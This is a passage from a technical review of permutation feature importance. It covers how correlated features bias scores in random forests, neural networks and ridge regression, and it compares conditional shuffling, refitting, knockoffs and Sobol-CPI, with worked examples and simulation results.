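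In random forests, Breiman's score is computed tree by tree and so keeps the inflation of single trees, while PermFIT scores the whole forest. In simulations by Mi and colleagues with 5,000 rows and a correlation of 0.8, Breiman's score gave false positives for 93.8% of the null features that were correlated only with one another, compared with 3.3% for PermFIT. Part of that difference comes from the different standard errors in the two tests, since Breiman's version already had a false positive rate of about 9% with independent features, but the rise from 9% to 94% requires correlation.

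An ensemble can't average away errors that all its members share. The members normally learn from resamples of one data set, so they all pick up the same chance patterns. Averaging least-squares models over many resamples gives almost the same coefficients as fitting one model to the full sample, and X2's expected importance stays at 0.085. The neural-network models in PermFIT were ensembles selected from 100 networks trained on resampled data, and they still had a false-positive rate of around 20%.

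A penalty on the coefficients also lowers variance. In the running example with 100 rows, a ridge penalty of 0.1 cuts X2's variance inflation from 0.085 to 0.018. But the bias from this penalty adds the 0.11 calculated earlier to X2's score, so the total inflation is larger than without the penalty. With only 25 rows, the total would be about 0.34 under least squares and about 0.18 under ridge, so the penalty would help.

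Deep networks have another source of variance because their training starts from random weights. A linear model trained by gradient descent shows the same effect. Suppose its two weights start at independent random values with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it trains on unlimited data for 50 steps of size 0.1. Almost none of the weights' initial sum remains after training, but 61% of their initial difference does, because the data barely constrain the difference. The remaining randomness inflates X2's score by 0.082, about as much as fitting least squares to only 100 rows does, and more data wouldn't reduce it.

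Averaging ten such models from different random starts lowers the inflation to 0.008. Averaging does not reduce the bias from stopping early, which adds another 0.165 to X2's score. The predictions of real networks also differ most where data are sparse, as Hooker and Mentch found when they compared 100 small networks. Analysts therefore have good reason to train several networks from different starting weights and score their average prediction, rather than score a single network.

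## What experiments with correlated features found, and why they disagree

Some experiments found that permutation importance rates correlated features too highly, while others found that correlation pushes their scores toward zero. Most of the disagreement arises because researchers held different things constant as they raised the correlation. The rest concerns errors that the fitted models actually make.

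### Ranks that rise with correlation

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revised version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Since f is additive and each feature has variance 1/12, the true marginal importance is the squared coefficient divided by 6:

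| Features | Coefficient | True importance |
|---|---|---|
| X1 to X5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| X6 | 0 | 0 |
| X7 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| X8 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| X9 | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| X10 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

X1 and X2 were either independent or linked by a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9. To produce a linked pair, one draws two normal variables with that correlation and replaces each value with its percentile, which makes each variable uniform but keeps the two strongly correlated. All the other features were independent.

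For each simulated data set of 2,000 rows, Hooker and colleagues fitted a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear model. They computed permutation importance on the training rows, and for the forests they also computed Breiman's version on left-out rows. Then they ranked the features from least to most important and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

When X1 and X2 were independent, all three kinds of model recovered the true order, including the tie between X1 and X5. At a correlation of 0.9, only the linear models still did. The forests and networks ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked X1 and X2 above X9 as well, even though X9's true importance is 44% greater than X1's.

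In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of X1 and X2 to 0.8, the same as X8. Counting up from the least important feature, these three share ranks 3 to 5, so their true average rank is 4. The experiment covered seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000, with 20 simulations each. In small samples, correlation made X1 and X2 look more important than X3, X4 and X5. This effect disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the ranks of X1 and X2 also fell as the sample grew, but never below 4.

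The small-sample effect was particularly marked in Breiman's version, so scoring on the training rows can't be the main cause.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that large bias requires both a flexible learner and correlated features. Correlation was necessary for large bias in the ranks in their design, but a flexible learner is not necessary in general. Ridge regression, a linear method, splits X1's effect between X1 and X2 in the running example even with unlimited data. The linear models in their study did well because they had no penalty, the true function was linear, and the noise was very small.

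These errors matter when an analyst uses the ranking to discard features. If she repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature and refits, she may keep both members of a correlated pair, although the second adds little to the first, and drop an independent feature with a larger effect.

### What trees and networks predict far from the data

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues returned to two correlated features with f(x) = x1 and 200 training rows, and averaged the predictions of 100 forests. In the region with training data, the lines of equal prediction were vertical, as they should be for a function of x1 alone. Outside that region the lines were diagonal, so the predictions there also depended on x2.

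This happens because a regression tree cuts the feature space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average target of the training rows in each leaf. Suppose shuffling produces the point (0.95, 0.05), in the empty bottom-right corner of the square. The leaf containing this point must extend far enough to include some training rows. It can extend up to rows near (0.95, 0.95), whose average target is about 0.95, the correct prediction for this point, or left to rows near (0.05, 0.05), whose average target is about 0.05.

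Hooker and colleagues call the training rows that could share a leaf with a point its potential nearest neighbours. For a point in a corner with no training data, almost any row qualifies. If the leaf covering that corner extends in one direction in half the trees and in the other direction in the rest, the forest predicts about 0.5 there.

When shuffling moves X2 from 0.95 to 0.05 in a row with x1 = 0.95, f doesn't change, but the forest's prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.5, so the null feature X2 appears important. When shuffling moves X1 from 0.05 to 0.95 in a row with x2 = 0.05, f rises by 0.9 but the forest's prediction rises by only 0.45, so X1 appears less important than it is. Ridge regression divides an effect between correlated features in the same way. The forest's error is a bias, because the average forest has the same error.

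But in the ten-feature simulation the ranks of X1 and X2 rose together, which division can't cause. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second mechanism. Because the two features are positively correlated and both raise the target, the rows along the diagonal carry a strong joint signal, and the trees split more often on at least one of the two.

Neural networks went wrong in a different way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on the same two-feature problem and found that the standard deviation of their predictions grew sharply away from the diagonal. They suspect something like the wild oscillation of high-degree polynomials outside the range of the data. Because the networks' predictions differ in the corners, the gap is mainly variance inflation.

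They also plotted how the prediction for a single row changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The curves followed the true function reasonably well within the range covered by the data, but could depart far from the function outside it. In the ten-feature simulation, the networks' curves diverged considerably from the true function even after averaging over 50 simulations. Averaging that many fits removes most of the variance, so some of the networks' error may be bias.

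### A higher rank without a higher score

A feature's rank can rise because its own score is too high or because other features' scores are too low. Hooker and colleagues describe the correlated features as biased upward, but we can't tell that from ranks alone.

In ridge regression, the same order can arise when every score is too low. Suppose the features are standardised, the data are unlimited and the penalty is 0.6. Two features with correlation 0.9 each have a coefficient of 1, and two other features are independent of everything else.

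| Feature | True coefficient | Fitted coefficient | True importance | Ridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the correlated pair | 1 | 0.76 | 2 | 1.85 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.625 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Independent | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2.88 | 1.80 |

As in the simulation, the two correlated features rank highest, ahead of the feature with the larger coefficient, but their scores are slightly below their true importance. They rank highest because the penalty shrinks their joint effect least. That effect is the easiest to learn because the data vary most in the direction in which both features rise together.

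Something similar probably happens in forests. A leaf at the edge of the data can only average over rows further in, which pulls extreme predictions toward the middle and flattens the effect. Hooker and colleagues observed less flattening for X1 when it was correlated with X2, and noted that the comparison features were still flattened. In the earlier version, Hooker and Mentch explicitly gave the reduced edge bias as part of the explanation. So at least some of the inflated rank likely comes from underestimating the independent features.

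Breiman's version can also produce scores that really are too high, because it scores each tree separately. Suppose f(x) = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and each tree uses only one of them. Half the trees predict 1.9·x1 and half predict 1.9·x2, so the forest predicts 0.95·x1 + 0.95·x2.

At the shuffled point (1.5, −1.5), f and the forest's prediction are both 0, but the single trees predict 2.85 and −2.85. Scoring the whole forest gives each feature an importance of 1.99, almost exactly the true value of 2, while averaging the scores of the single trees gives 3.61. Real trees split on both features, so their predictions differ less than in this example, but the calculation fits the finding that small-sample inflation was strongest in Breiman's version.

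### Forests with unequal effects

A decade earlier, Strobl and colleagues had simulated twelve features, four of them correlated (X1 to X4), and found that forests' importance scores were too high for correlated features. They gave two causes. First, the trees tend to split on these features, especially in early splits. Second, shuffling a feature breaks its link to the other features as well as to the target, so they argue that a positive score could reflect either link.

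The second argument doesn't hold for the true function, under which the null feature X4 scores 0 whatever its correlations. Shuffling exposes an error that tree building (or fitted noise) introduced into the model.

Nicodemus, Malley, Strobl and colleagues (2010) repeated this design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* because earlier studies, including one by Nicodemus and Malley, seemed to contradict one another. They simulated 500 data sets of 2,000 rows and grew 5,000 trees on each, with 1, 3 or 8 candidate features per split. They used both ordinary random forests and conditional inference forests, which choose splits by statistical tests.

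Both kinds of forest gave the correlated features higher scores than uncorrelated features with coefficients of the same size. The study also measures X4's advantage in early splits by correlation with the target, which is 0.78 for X4 and −0.36 for X5.

With more candidates per split, the scores came closer to the pattern of the true coefficients. At eight candidates, the scores of X3 and X4 had fallen clearly relative to those of the features with large effects. (In their conclusion, Nicodemus and colleagues warn that a large number of candidates can inflate the scores of correlated features, which doesn't match this result.)

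Strobl and colleagues found that, across all splits, the trees still used X3 and X4 more often than their uncorrelated counterparts. Nicodemus and colleagues instead found a slight preference for uncorrelated features, and attribute the difference to settings that control the depth of the trees. The importance scores favoured the correlated features in both studies. How often a forest uses a feature is therefore a poor guide to the feature's importance score, because an early split affects far more rows than a late one.

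Nicodemus and colleagues also ran a version in which no feature affected the target. The forest then had no effect to flatten or divide, so only variance inflation could explain a difference in scores. Correlated features scored about 0.014 higher than the others in ordinary forests, and less than 0.001 higher in conditional inference forests. For comparison, the true importance of X1 in the main design is 50.

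The paper calls this inflation negligible, which is true for ranking features. The inflation matters more if the analyst divides the score by its standard error, as some forest software does. The standard error shrinks as trees are added, so even a tiny excess can look large. Nicodemus and colleagues found that this scaled score was clearly inflated for correlated features even when no feature affected the target.

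Variance could play a larger role when features do have effects than it did in the noise-only version. If some trees rely on X1 and others on X4, their predictions for shuffled rows differ more as the effect grows, as in the forest of one-feature trees above.

Nicodemus and colleagues argue that whether the higher scores should be called bias depends on the application. In a genome-wide study, genetic markers that lie close together on the chromosome are correlated, so a high score for a marker next to the causal one may help to locate the right region. In a small study that aims to separate causal features from their correlates, the same score is misleading. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* takes a similar view, but adds that someone used to regression coefficients would not expect this behaviour.

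That is a reasonable defence of the score as a screening tool. It doesn't make the score a good estimate of X4's true permutation importance, which is 0.

### When correlation lowers the truth itself

Toloşi and Lengauer gave the opposite warning in *Classification with correlated features* (2011). They observed, according to Gregorutti and colleagues, that highly predictive features in a correlated group can score lower than less predictive features outside it, and that the scores depend on the size of the group. They called this "correlation bias". Yet both sides cite the paper in support. Hooker and colleagues mention it as an earlier observation of the patterns in their own simulations.

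Gregorutti and colleagues' earlier formula for two equally predictive features, 2·(τ/(1 + c))², explains the first observation. If each feature's correlation with the target, τ, is 0.7, its true importance falls from 0.98 to 0.27 as the correlation between the features, c, rises from 0 to 0.9.

The formula holds each feature's correlation with the target fixed, whereas Hooker and colleagues hold the coefficients fixed. These can't both stay fixed as two features become more correlated. If the coefficients stay the same, each feature increasingly reflects the other's effect, so its correlation with the target rises. To keep that correlation at 0.7, the coefficients have to shrink.

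The table shows both cases for a target that has variance 1 when the features are uncorrelated. On the right, the noise variance stays at 0.02.

| Correlation between the features | Coefficients, if correlation with the target stays at 0.7 | True importance | Correlation with the target, if coefficients stay at 0.7 | True importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
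| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Each row on the left describes a different data-generating process, and the feature's true importance declines from row to row. A score of 0.27 in the last row would be correct. On the right, the effects stay the same, so any change in the score as the correlation rises must be error. Hooker, Strobl, Nicodemus and their colleagues also kept the effects the same in their experiments.

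Shuffling one feature does less damage in the last row because the coefficient is only 0.37. Gregorutti and colleagues write that it does little damage because the other feature carries similar information. This explanation is less convincing than their formula, because permutation importance keeps the function fixed, so the other feature can't take over. It would be a good explanation of refit importance, where a new model can shift weight to the remaining feature.

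In their own forests, the scores of correlated features closely followed the theoretical curve, whereas Hooker and colleagues found that correlated features ranked too high relative to independent ones. Both results can be true if correlated features with equal effects score about right and independent ones score too low. This is at most a likely explanation, because the two designs also differ in other ways, such as the number of features that affect the target.

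The two findings create opposite risks for an analyst who discards features by rank. In an example by Gregorutti and colleagues, two features with correlation 0.9 each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target, and four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6. The correlated features have a true importance of 0.27 each and the independent features 0.72 each. A single ranking therefore places the correlated pair behind all four, even though either one of the pair would be the best choice for a model with only one feature.

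The scores here are correct but make a correlated pair look dispensable, while in the simulation by Hooker and colleagues the scores are wrong and make a correlated pair look indispensable. A general rule for raising or lowering the scores of correlated features could not fix both problems.

### Correlated features whose effects offset each other

For negatively correlated features, the formula from Gregorutti and colleagues gives the reverse result, with importance rising as the correlation strengthens. If each of two features has a correlation of 0.3 with the target, its true importance is 0.18 when the correlation between the features is c = 0, 0.72 at c = −0.5 and 4.5 at c = −0.8. The coefficients rise from 0.3 to 1.5. When one feature is high, the other tends to be low, so their effects largely cancel, and each needs a large coefficient to have even a modest correlation with the target.

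The correlation c can only be so negative, because the two features together account for a share 2τ²/(1 + c) of the target's variance, which can't exceed 1. The lowest possible c is −0.82 when τ = 0.3 but −0.02 when τ = 0.7, so the earlier example allows almost no negative correlation.

The important distinction is whether the features' effects reinforce or offset each other. Two positively correlated features offset each other if one raises the target and the other lowers it. The sign of the correlation has no meaning on its own, because reversing one feature's scale flips it.

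All the experiments that found correlated features overrated used features whose effects reinforced each other. Hooker and colleagues used positive correlations and positive coefficients. Strobl and Nicodemus and their colleagues did the same for every correlated feature that had an effect. The forest experiment by Gregorutti and colleagues covered only correlations from 0 to 1.

When the features' effects offset each other, the error can go the other way. Suppose the correlation in the earlier ridge model changes from 0.9 to −0.9, while the penalty stays at 0.6 and both true coefficients stay at 1. The true importance of each feature is still 2. But the sum of the two features now varies very little, so the penalty shrinks both fitted coefficients to 0.14, and each feature's score drops from 1.85 to 0.07.

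Forests may have the same weakness. Each feature's covariance with the target falls from 1.9 to 0.1, so a tree that evaluates one feature at a time would gain little by splitting on either. The claim that permutation importance overrates correlated features is therefore too general, though the experiments support it for features whose effects reinforce each other.

### Accurate models in which no feature looks important

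Analysts often meet a model that predicts very well although no single feature has a high score. The second observation by Toloşi and Lengauer, about group size, offers one explanation. For p features that all have correlation τ with the target and correlation c with one another, Gregorutti and colleagues derive a true importance for each feature of

2·(τ/(1 − c + p·c))².

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the values they used in their forest experiment, the importance of each feature falls quickly while the accuracy of the best model rises:

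| Features in the group | R² of the true function | True importance of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| 62 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

With 62 features, the true function accounts for 96% of the target's variance, yet shuffling any one feature barely changes its predictions. The low scores are correct, because each feature has a very small coefficient and the accuracy comes from adding up many small contributions. Shuffling the whole group together would give an importance of 1.93.

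A low score is correct in the group of 62, but one can also be an underestimate caused by a learner's error. In the earlier example of ten correlated features, the average model spread X1's effect over all ten, so X1 scored 0.04 instead of 2.

In the prostate cancer study by Efron that *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites, the low scores could mean that many genes each contribute a little, or that the model has spread the effect of a few genes across others correlated with them. Shuffling the genes as a group wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the joint score is high in both cases. Telling them apart requires rows in which the correlated features have clearly different values, and such rows become rarer as the correlation rises.

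## What conditional shuffling and refitting correct, and what they leave

Most of the errors described so far arise because marginal shuffling evaluates a model at feature combinations that are rare or absent in the training data. Conditional shuffling and refitting both avoid those combinations, which removes most of the false importance assigned to null features. But both methods measure a different quantity, what a feature adds to prediction beyond the other features, and neither corrects a model that understates an effect.

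### A covariance instead of three error terms

Let X̃ be the input after conditional shuffling of feature j. The new value comes from the same conditional distribution as the old one, so X̃ and X have the same distribution. Under squared loss, the model's conditional importance is

E[(Y − f̂(X̃))²] − E[(Y − f̂(X))²].

If we multiply out both squares, E[Y²] cancels. So do E[f̂(X̃)²] and E[f̂(X)²], because X̃ and X have the same distribution. This leaves 2E[Y·f̂(X)] − 2E[Y·f̂(X̃)]. On held-out rows the noise averages to zero, so f(X) can replace Y in both terms. Given the other features, f(X) and f̂(X̃) are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The difference is therefore a covariance:

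conditional importance of f̂ = 2E[Cov(f(X), f̂(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

Replacing f̂ with f in the formula gives the true conditional importance, 2E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)]. The same formula appeared earlier for independent features, where ordinary and conditional shuffling are equivalent. Under conditional shuffling, it holds however the features depend on each other.

A null feature therefore scores exactly zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Once the other features are fixed, f doesn't vary with the null feature, so the covariance is zero. The result extends to other losses if Y is independent of the feature given the others, because (X̃, Y) then has the same distribution as (X, Y) and the expected loss is the same for both.

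The formula is also linear in f̂, so the average score over training samples is the score of the average model. Its gap from the true importance is 2E[Cov(f(X), b(X) | X₋ⱼ)], which has no variance term and is zero for an unbiased learner. For example, the models 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 1.1·x1 − 0.1·x2 give X1 conditional scores of 0.342 and 0.418, which average to the true 0.38. X2 scores 0 in both models, whereas marginal shuffling gave it 0.018. With conditional shuffling, scoring a forest tree by tree, as Breiman did, no longer inflates the result.

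A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a model can overestimate a feature's conditional importance only if f̂ varies more with the feature, given the others, than f does. The model 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 varies more, and X1 scores 0.57 instead of 0.38. The model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 varies less, and X1 scores only 0.19. X2 scores 0 under both models. Conditional shuffling therefore removes the importance that X2 wrongly received, but it doesn't correct the second model's underestimate of X1.

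The test loss now limits the error, which it didn't do under marginal shuffling:

|importance of f̂ − true importance| ≤ 2·√(total Sobol index · excess test loss).

For 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, the excess loss is 0.05 and the bound is 0.195, just above the actual error of 0.19 in the conditional score for X1. This error goes to zero as the excess loss does, whatever the density of the features. At a correlation of 0.99, the same model has an excess loss of 0.005, and its conditional score for X1 is off by 0.02, while its marginal score is off by about 1.5.

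All of this requires held-out rows. With least squares and 100 training rows, X2 has an expected conditional score of 0.02 on the training rows. This is the contribution of fitted noise calculated earlier, which conditional shuffling doesn't remove.

### Drawing from the conditional distribution

The results above assume exact draws from the conditional distribution, which an analyst has to estimate. In the running example, suppose the replacement for X2 keeps its variance of 1 but has correlation r with X1, where the original had 0.9. The score of X2 under a linear model is then

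2·(1 − β̂1)·β̂2·(0.9 − r).

Marginal shuffling has r = 0 and exact conditional shuffling has r = 0.9. An imperfect conditional sampler falls between the two, so it keeps part of marginal shuffling's error.

The simplest samplers sort the rows into subgroups with similar values of the other features and shuffle within each subgroup. Strobl and colleagues took the subgroup boundaries from the cutpoints of the forest's own trees. For the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, X2 scores 0.45 with no subgroups, 0.16 with two subgroups split at the median of X1, and 0.018 with ten subgroups of equal size. But Zhu and Apley (*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, 2025) point out that when many features are correlated, the subgroups have to be wide, so some extrapolation remains. With nine other features, splitting each one only at its median already makes 512 subgroups, most of them empty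 in a small data set.

Residual resampling predicts the feature from the others and adds a shuffled prediction error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, in the limit, it samples from the feature's conditional distribution given the others if two conditions hold. The feature must equal a function of the others plus independent noise, as it does for jointly normal features, and the regression must converge to that function. The first condition fails when the spread of the errors depends on the other features. For example, if incomes vary widely among adults but hardly at all among children, adding an adult's error to a child's predicted income can make it unrealistically high.

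Bounded features cause a related problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* plots two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, and residual resampling puts some of the new points outside the unit square. The proposed remedy has three steps:

1. Convert each feature to normal scores, so that its quantiles match those of a standard normal variable.
2. Resample the residuals on that scale.
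3. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values can't leave the observed range, because the method changes only a value's rank. They have exactly the right distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, meaning that the features' normal scores are jointly normal. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that Gaussian samplers and copulas perform poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate.

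Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built for all features together so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A null feature therefore still scores zero. But a copy need not be independent of the original given the other features, and the factor of two between conditional importance and the total Sobol index depends on that independence. With a common construction that treats all features alike, X1's knockoff score under the true function is 0.40 instead of 0.38 in the running example. In a group of ten features with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the score is 0.40 instead of 0.22. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* equates the knockoff score with twice the total Sobol index, which doesn't hold in general.

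More flexible samplers make fewer assumptions but need more data. Chamma and colleagues suggest training a random forest to predict the feature from the others and drawing replacement values from its leaves. Normalizing flows, neural networks that transform simple noise into a realistic distribution, are sound in theory, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider them impractical because they need so many training rows.

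Reyero Lobo and colleagues also bound how much a poor sampler can raise the false-positive rate of a significance test. At level α, the rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the estimated and the true conditional distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. This distance is measured over the whole column of test values, so small errors in each row add up as the test set grows.

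### Two chances to recognise a null feature

The formula for X2's score multiplies a model error by a sampler error, so the score is zero if either error is zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness and prove a general version. For any continuous model and any bounded continuous loss, the score of a null feature converges to zero if the sampler converges to the true conditional distribution. The score also converges to zero with any sampler if the model stops depending on the feature as the training sample grows.

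Marginal shuffling counts as "any sampler", so the second half of the theorem covers it too. The advantage of conditional shuffling is therefore that it still works when the model keeps relying on the null feature, as ridge regression does at a fixed penalty. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that most learners do stop relying on null features, and for random forests they cite a proof that trees eventually split only on relevant features. That proof assumes independent features, however, and in the simulations by Strobl and colleagues forests often split on a null feature that was correlated with relevant ones. The first half of the theorem also excludes trees and forests, because it requires continuity and their predictions jump.

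When both the model and the sampler improve with more data, their errors multiply. Suppose the analyst fits a linear model by least squares to 100 rows and, for residual resampling, fits the regression of X2 on X1 to another 100. The expected scores of X2 on held-out rows are then:

| Method | Expected score of X2 (truth 0) | Size with n training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal shuffling | 0.085 | proportional to 1/n |
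| Refitting without X2 | −0.01 | proportional to 1/n |
| Residual resampling | 0.0002 | proportional to 1/n² |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove the last two rates for linear models with normal features. More generally, conditional shuffling replaces one hard problem, predicting Y without the feature, with another, predicting the feature from the other features. They argue that this helps when the second problem is easier, which they expect when all the features come from the same source, such as one measuring device. Solving the second problem also requires no labelled data.

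Double robustness holds only for null features. For a relevant feature, the model must also be correct, as X1's score of 0.19 showed.

### Error rates in simulations

Chamma and colleagues tested residual resampling with a deep neural network as the prediction model and a random forest to predict each feature from the others. Besides the simulations described earlier, they used 50 features, correlated at 0.8 within blocks, with five kinds of target, including a linear one, one built only from interactions and one for classification. With 100 to 1,000 rows, only conditional shuffling kept false positives to the intended 5% in all five settings. It also separated relevant from null features slightly better than marginal shuffling.

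They then compared nine methods at 1,000 rows. Refitting, knockoffs and conditional shuffling of a random forest also controlled false positives reliably, but had low power (they often missed relevant features). Only conditional shuffling of the neural network combined reliable control with high power across the settings. The subgroup method of Strobl and colleagues had high power but less consistent error rates. So the prediction model matters as much as the kind of shuffling, and a method can have few false positives just because it identifies few features as relevant.

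The theoretical support for these error rates is weaker than the evidence from simulations. Chamma and colleagues derive their test from a normal approximation, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the approximation fails for null features, because the leading term of the score's variance vanishes. They also added an artificial null feature, a noisy function of the original features, to a real breast cancer data set and varied its correlation with those features. Conditional shuffling gave it no importance at any correlation.

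### Retraining the model

Refitting measures most directly what a feature adds, but it needs a second, smaller model trained without the feature. The error of the score is

(excess loss of the smaller model) − (excess loss of the full model),

and it can have either sign. The score is too high if the smaller model falls further short of its optimum, and too low if the full model does. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give two reasons why the excess losses don't cancel. The analyst optimises the two models separately, so they may end in solutions of different quality, and models with different numbers of features have different estimation errors. The −0.01 in the table above is of the second kind, since the full model has one more coefficient to estimate.

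Two variants keep the number of features the same. Before the second model is trained, one shuffles the feature and the other replaces it with conditional draws. Either way, the second model learns that the column is useless. In the running example, the expected score of X2 is then 0 instead of −0.01. In the experiments in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shuffling one feature before retraining gave almost the same accuracy as removing it. Shuffling three or more features gave lower accuracy than removing them. With that many useless columns, a tree sometimes has only noise to choose from at a split.

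In a linear model where feature Xⱼ has coefficient βⱼ and depends linearly on the other features, each of the three retraining methods converges to βⱼ²·Var(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ), the total Sobol index. Conditional shuffling without retraining converges to twice that. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that Hooker and colleagues had treated the two limits as equal in a theorem. This factor of two doesn't affect rankings. On ten data sets of 200 rows from the ten-feature simulation described earlier, conditional shuffling and the retraining methods ranked the features in nearly the same order. All of them ranked X1 and X2 lower when the two became correlated.

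The choice of importance measure can change a conclusion. In one example, a random forest predicted the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Most features had similar ranks under ordinary permutation importance and under shuffling followed by retraining, but temperature ranked high on the first measure and low on the second. An analyst who screened features by permutation importance might keep temperature and drop the year, which adds more to the predictions. Temperature's high rank isn't necessarily an error, because the two measures have different targets and other features, such as the season, predict much of the temperature.

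Retraining takes more computation as the number of features grows. Bénard and colleagues avoid retraining random forests with a method they call Sobol-MDA. To remove a feature, they ignore every split on it and send a row down both branches. The row then ends up in several leaves, and the prediction is the average outcome of the training rows that share all of them. They prove that the resulting rise in error, divided by the variance of Y, converges to the normalised total Sobol index.

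Sobol-MDA uses trees that were grown with the feature present, so flaws in their structure can affect its scores. In the simplified forest from earlier, each tree uses only one of the two features. If the method ignores X2, half the trees have no feature left to predict with, and the null feature X2 scores 0.20. Real trees usually split on both features, which makes this problem smaller, but a forest retrained without X2 wouldn't have it at all.

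### Sobol-CPI

Reyero Lobo and colleagues combine the two approaches. By the law of total expectation, the best prediction without feature j is the average of f(X) over the feature's conditional distribution. Sobol-CPI therefore replaces the feature with k conditional draws, averages the model's k predictions and compares the loss of that average with the original loss. This requires no second prediction model. The difference in loss converges to (1 + 1/k) times the total Sobol index, so they multiply it by k/(k + 1). With one draw, this gives ordinary conditional importance divided by two.

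The number of draws determines which errors remain. With exact sampling and very many draws, the score of a fixed model is

total Sobol index − E[Var(f(X) − f̂(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

It can never be too high, and for a relevant feature its error is quadratic in the model's error, whereas the error of ordinary conditional importance is linear. But a null feature now gets a negative score whenever the model uses it. For the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, the methods compare as follows:

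| Method | Truth for X1 | Score of X1 | Score of X2 (truth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal shuffling | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Sobol-CPI, one draw | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Sobol-CPI, many draws | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Refitting, if the smaller model is perfect | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the same trade-off, preferring few draws for finding the relevant features and many for measuring their importance. They prove that Sobol-CPI with many draws is efficient, meaning that in large samples no other regular estimator is more precise without further assumptions about the data. The proof requires the errors of both the prediction model and the sampler to shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size.

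In a simulation with 50 correlated features and a target made of interactions, all versions of Sobol-CPI and refitting converged to the total Sobol index for a relevant feature, but refitting gave null features more variable scores than Sobol-CPI did. Marginal shuffling also gave the null features no importance in this simulation, where correlations were at most 0.6. The problems marginal shuffling has with null features thus depend on the model and the strength of the correlation.

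### Comparing scores with the right truth

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* tests its restricted permutations on the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and colleagues. When the correlation between X1 and X2 rises from 0 to 0.9, their true conditional importance falls from 0.167 to about 0.034. The true importance of the other features doesn't change, since they are independent of everything else. The paper's table of true values shows it rising by about 5%, which must be an estimation error. With restricted permutations, the estimates from the linear model and the neural network are very close to the true values, and those from the random forest vary more.

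With marginal shuffling, the scores of X1 and X2 under the linear model and the network stayed near their values for independent features. These scores were about right, because the true marginal importance is 0.167 at any correlation. The paper treats them as wrong because it compares them with the conditional target. Only the forest overestimated the marginal importance of X1 and X2, as its scores for them rose. The network's good result differs from what Hooker and colleagues found in the same design, which suggests that extrapolation depends on the details of training.

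The paper's second example is a set of 506 districts around Boston with 13 features. A linear regression with pairwise interactions had the best test R², 0.92. Marginal shuffling gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, an importance of about 220, although the variance of house prices is only 84. The predictions on shuffled rows were far worse than predicting the average price for every district. Restricted permutation reduced ZN's importance to 0.72. The random forest's importance scores hardly changed, presumably because a forest can't predict values beyond those in its training data.

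Part of the fall from 220 to 0.72 comes from the change of target, and nobody knows the true values. The example's third score, an importance of 54 for ZN from Gaussian knockoffs, is more worrying. Dependence between a feature and its knockoff can at most double the true score, so it can't explain the gap between 0.72 and 54. At least one of the two samplers must have been badly wrong. A model with many interactions is a hard test for any sampler because it can turn slightly unrealistic rows into absurd predictions.

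### Removing correlated features first

Zhou and colleagues correct forest scores in the opposite direction because they worry that correlated features mask one another. If three other features carry the same information as the one under study, shuffling it may hardly change the accuracy, and they consider the resulting low score a mistake. Their method removes all the features that are correlated with the one under study among cases with the same outcome. It then trains two forests, one with the feature under study and one without it, and the difference in accuracy is the corrected importance. A second version clusters the features and removes the others in the same cluster as the feature under study.

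In the running example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.83 given Y, so the method would remove one to score the other. With accurate models and squared loss, X1 would score 1 and the null feature X2 would score 0.81. These scores correctly measure how well each feature predicts Y on its own. But 0.81 is too high as an estimate of what X2 adds to X1 or of X2's true permutation importance, which is the same error that conditional shuffling removes.

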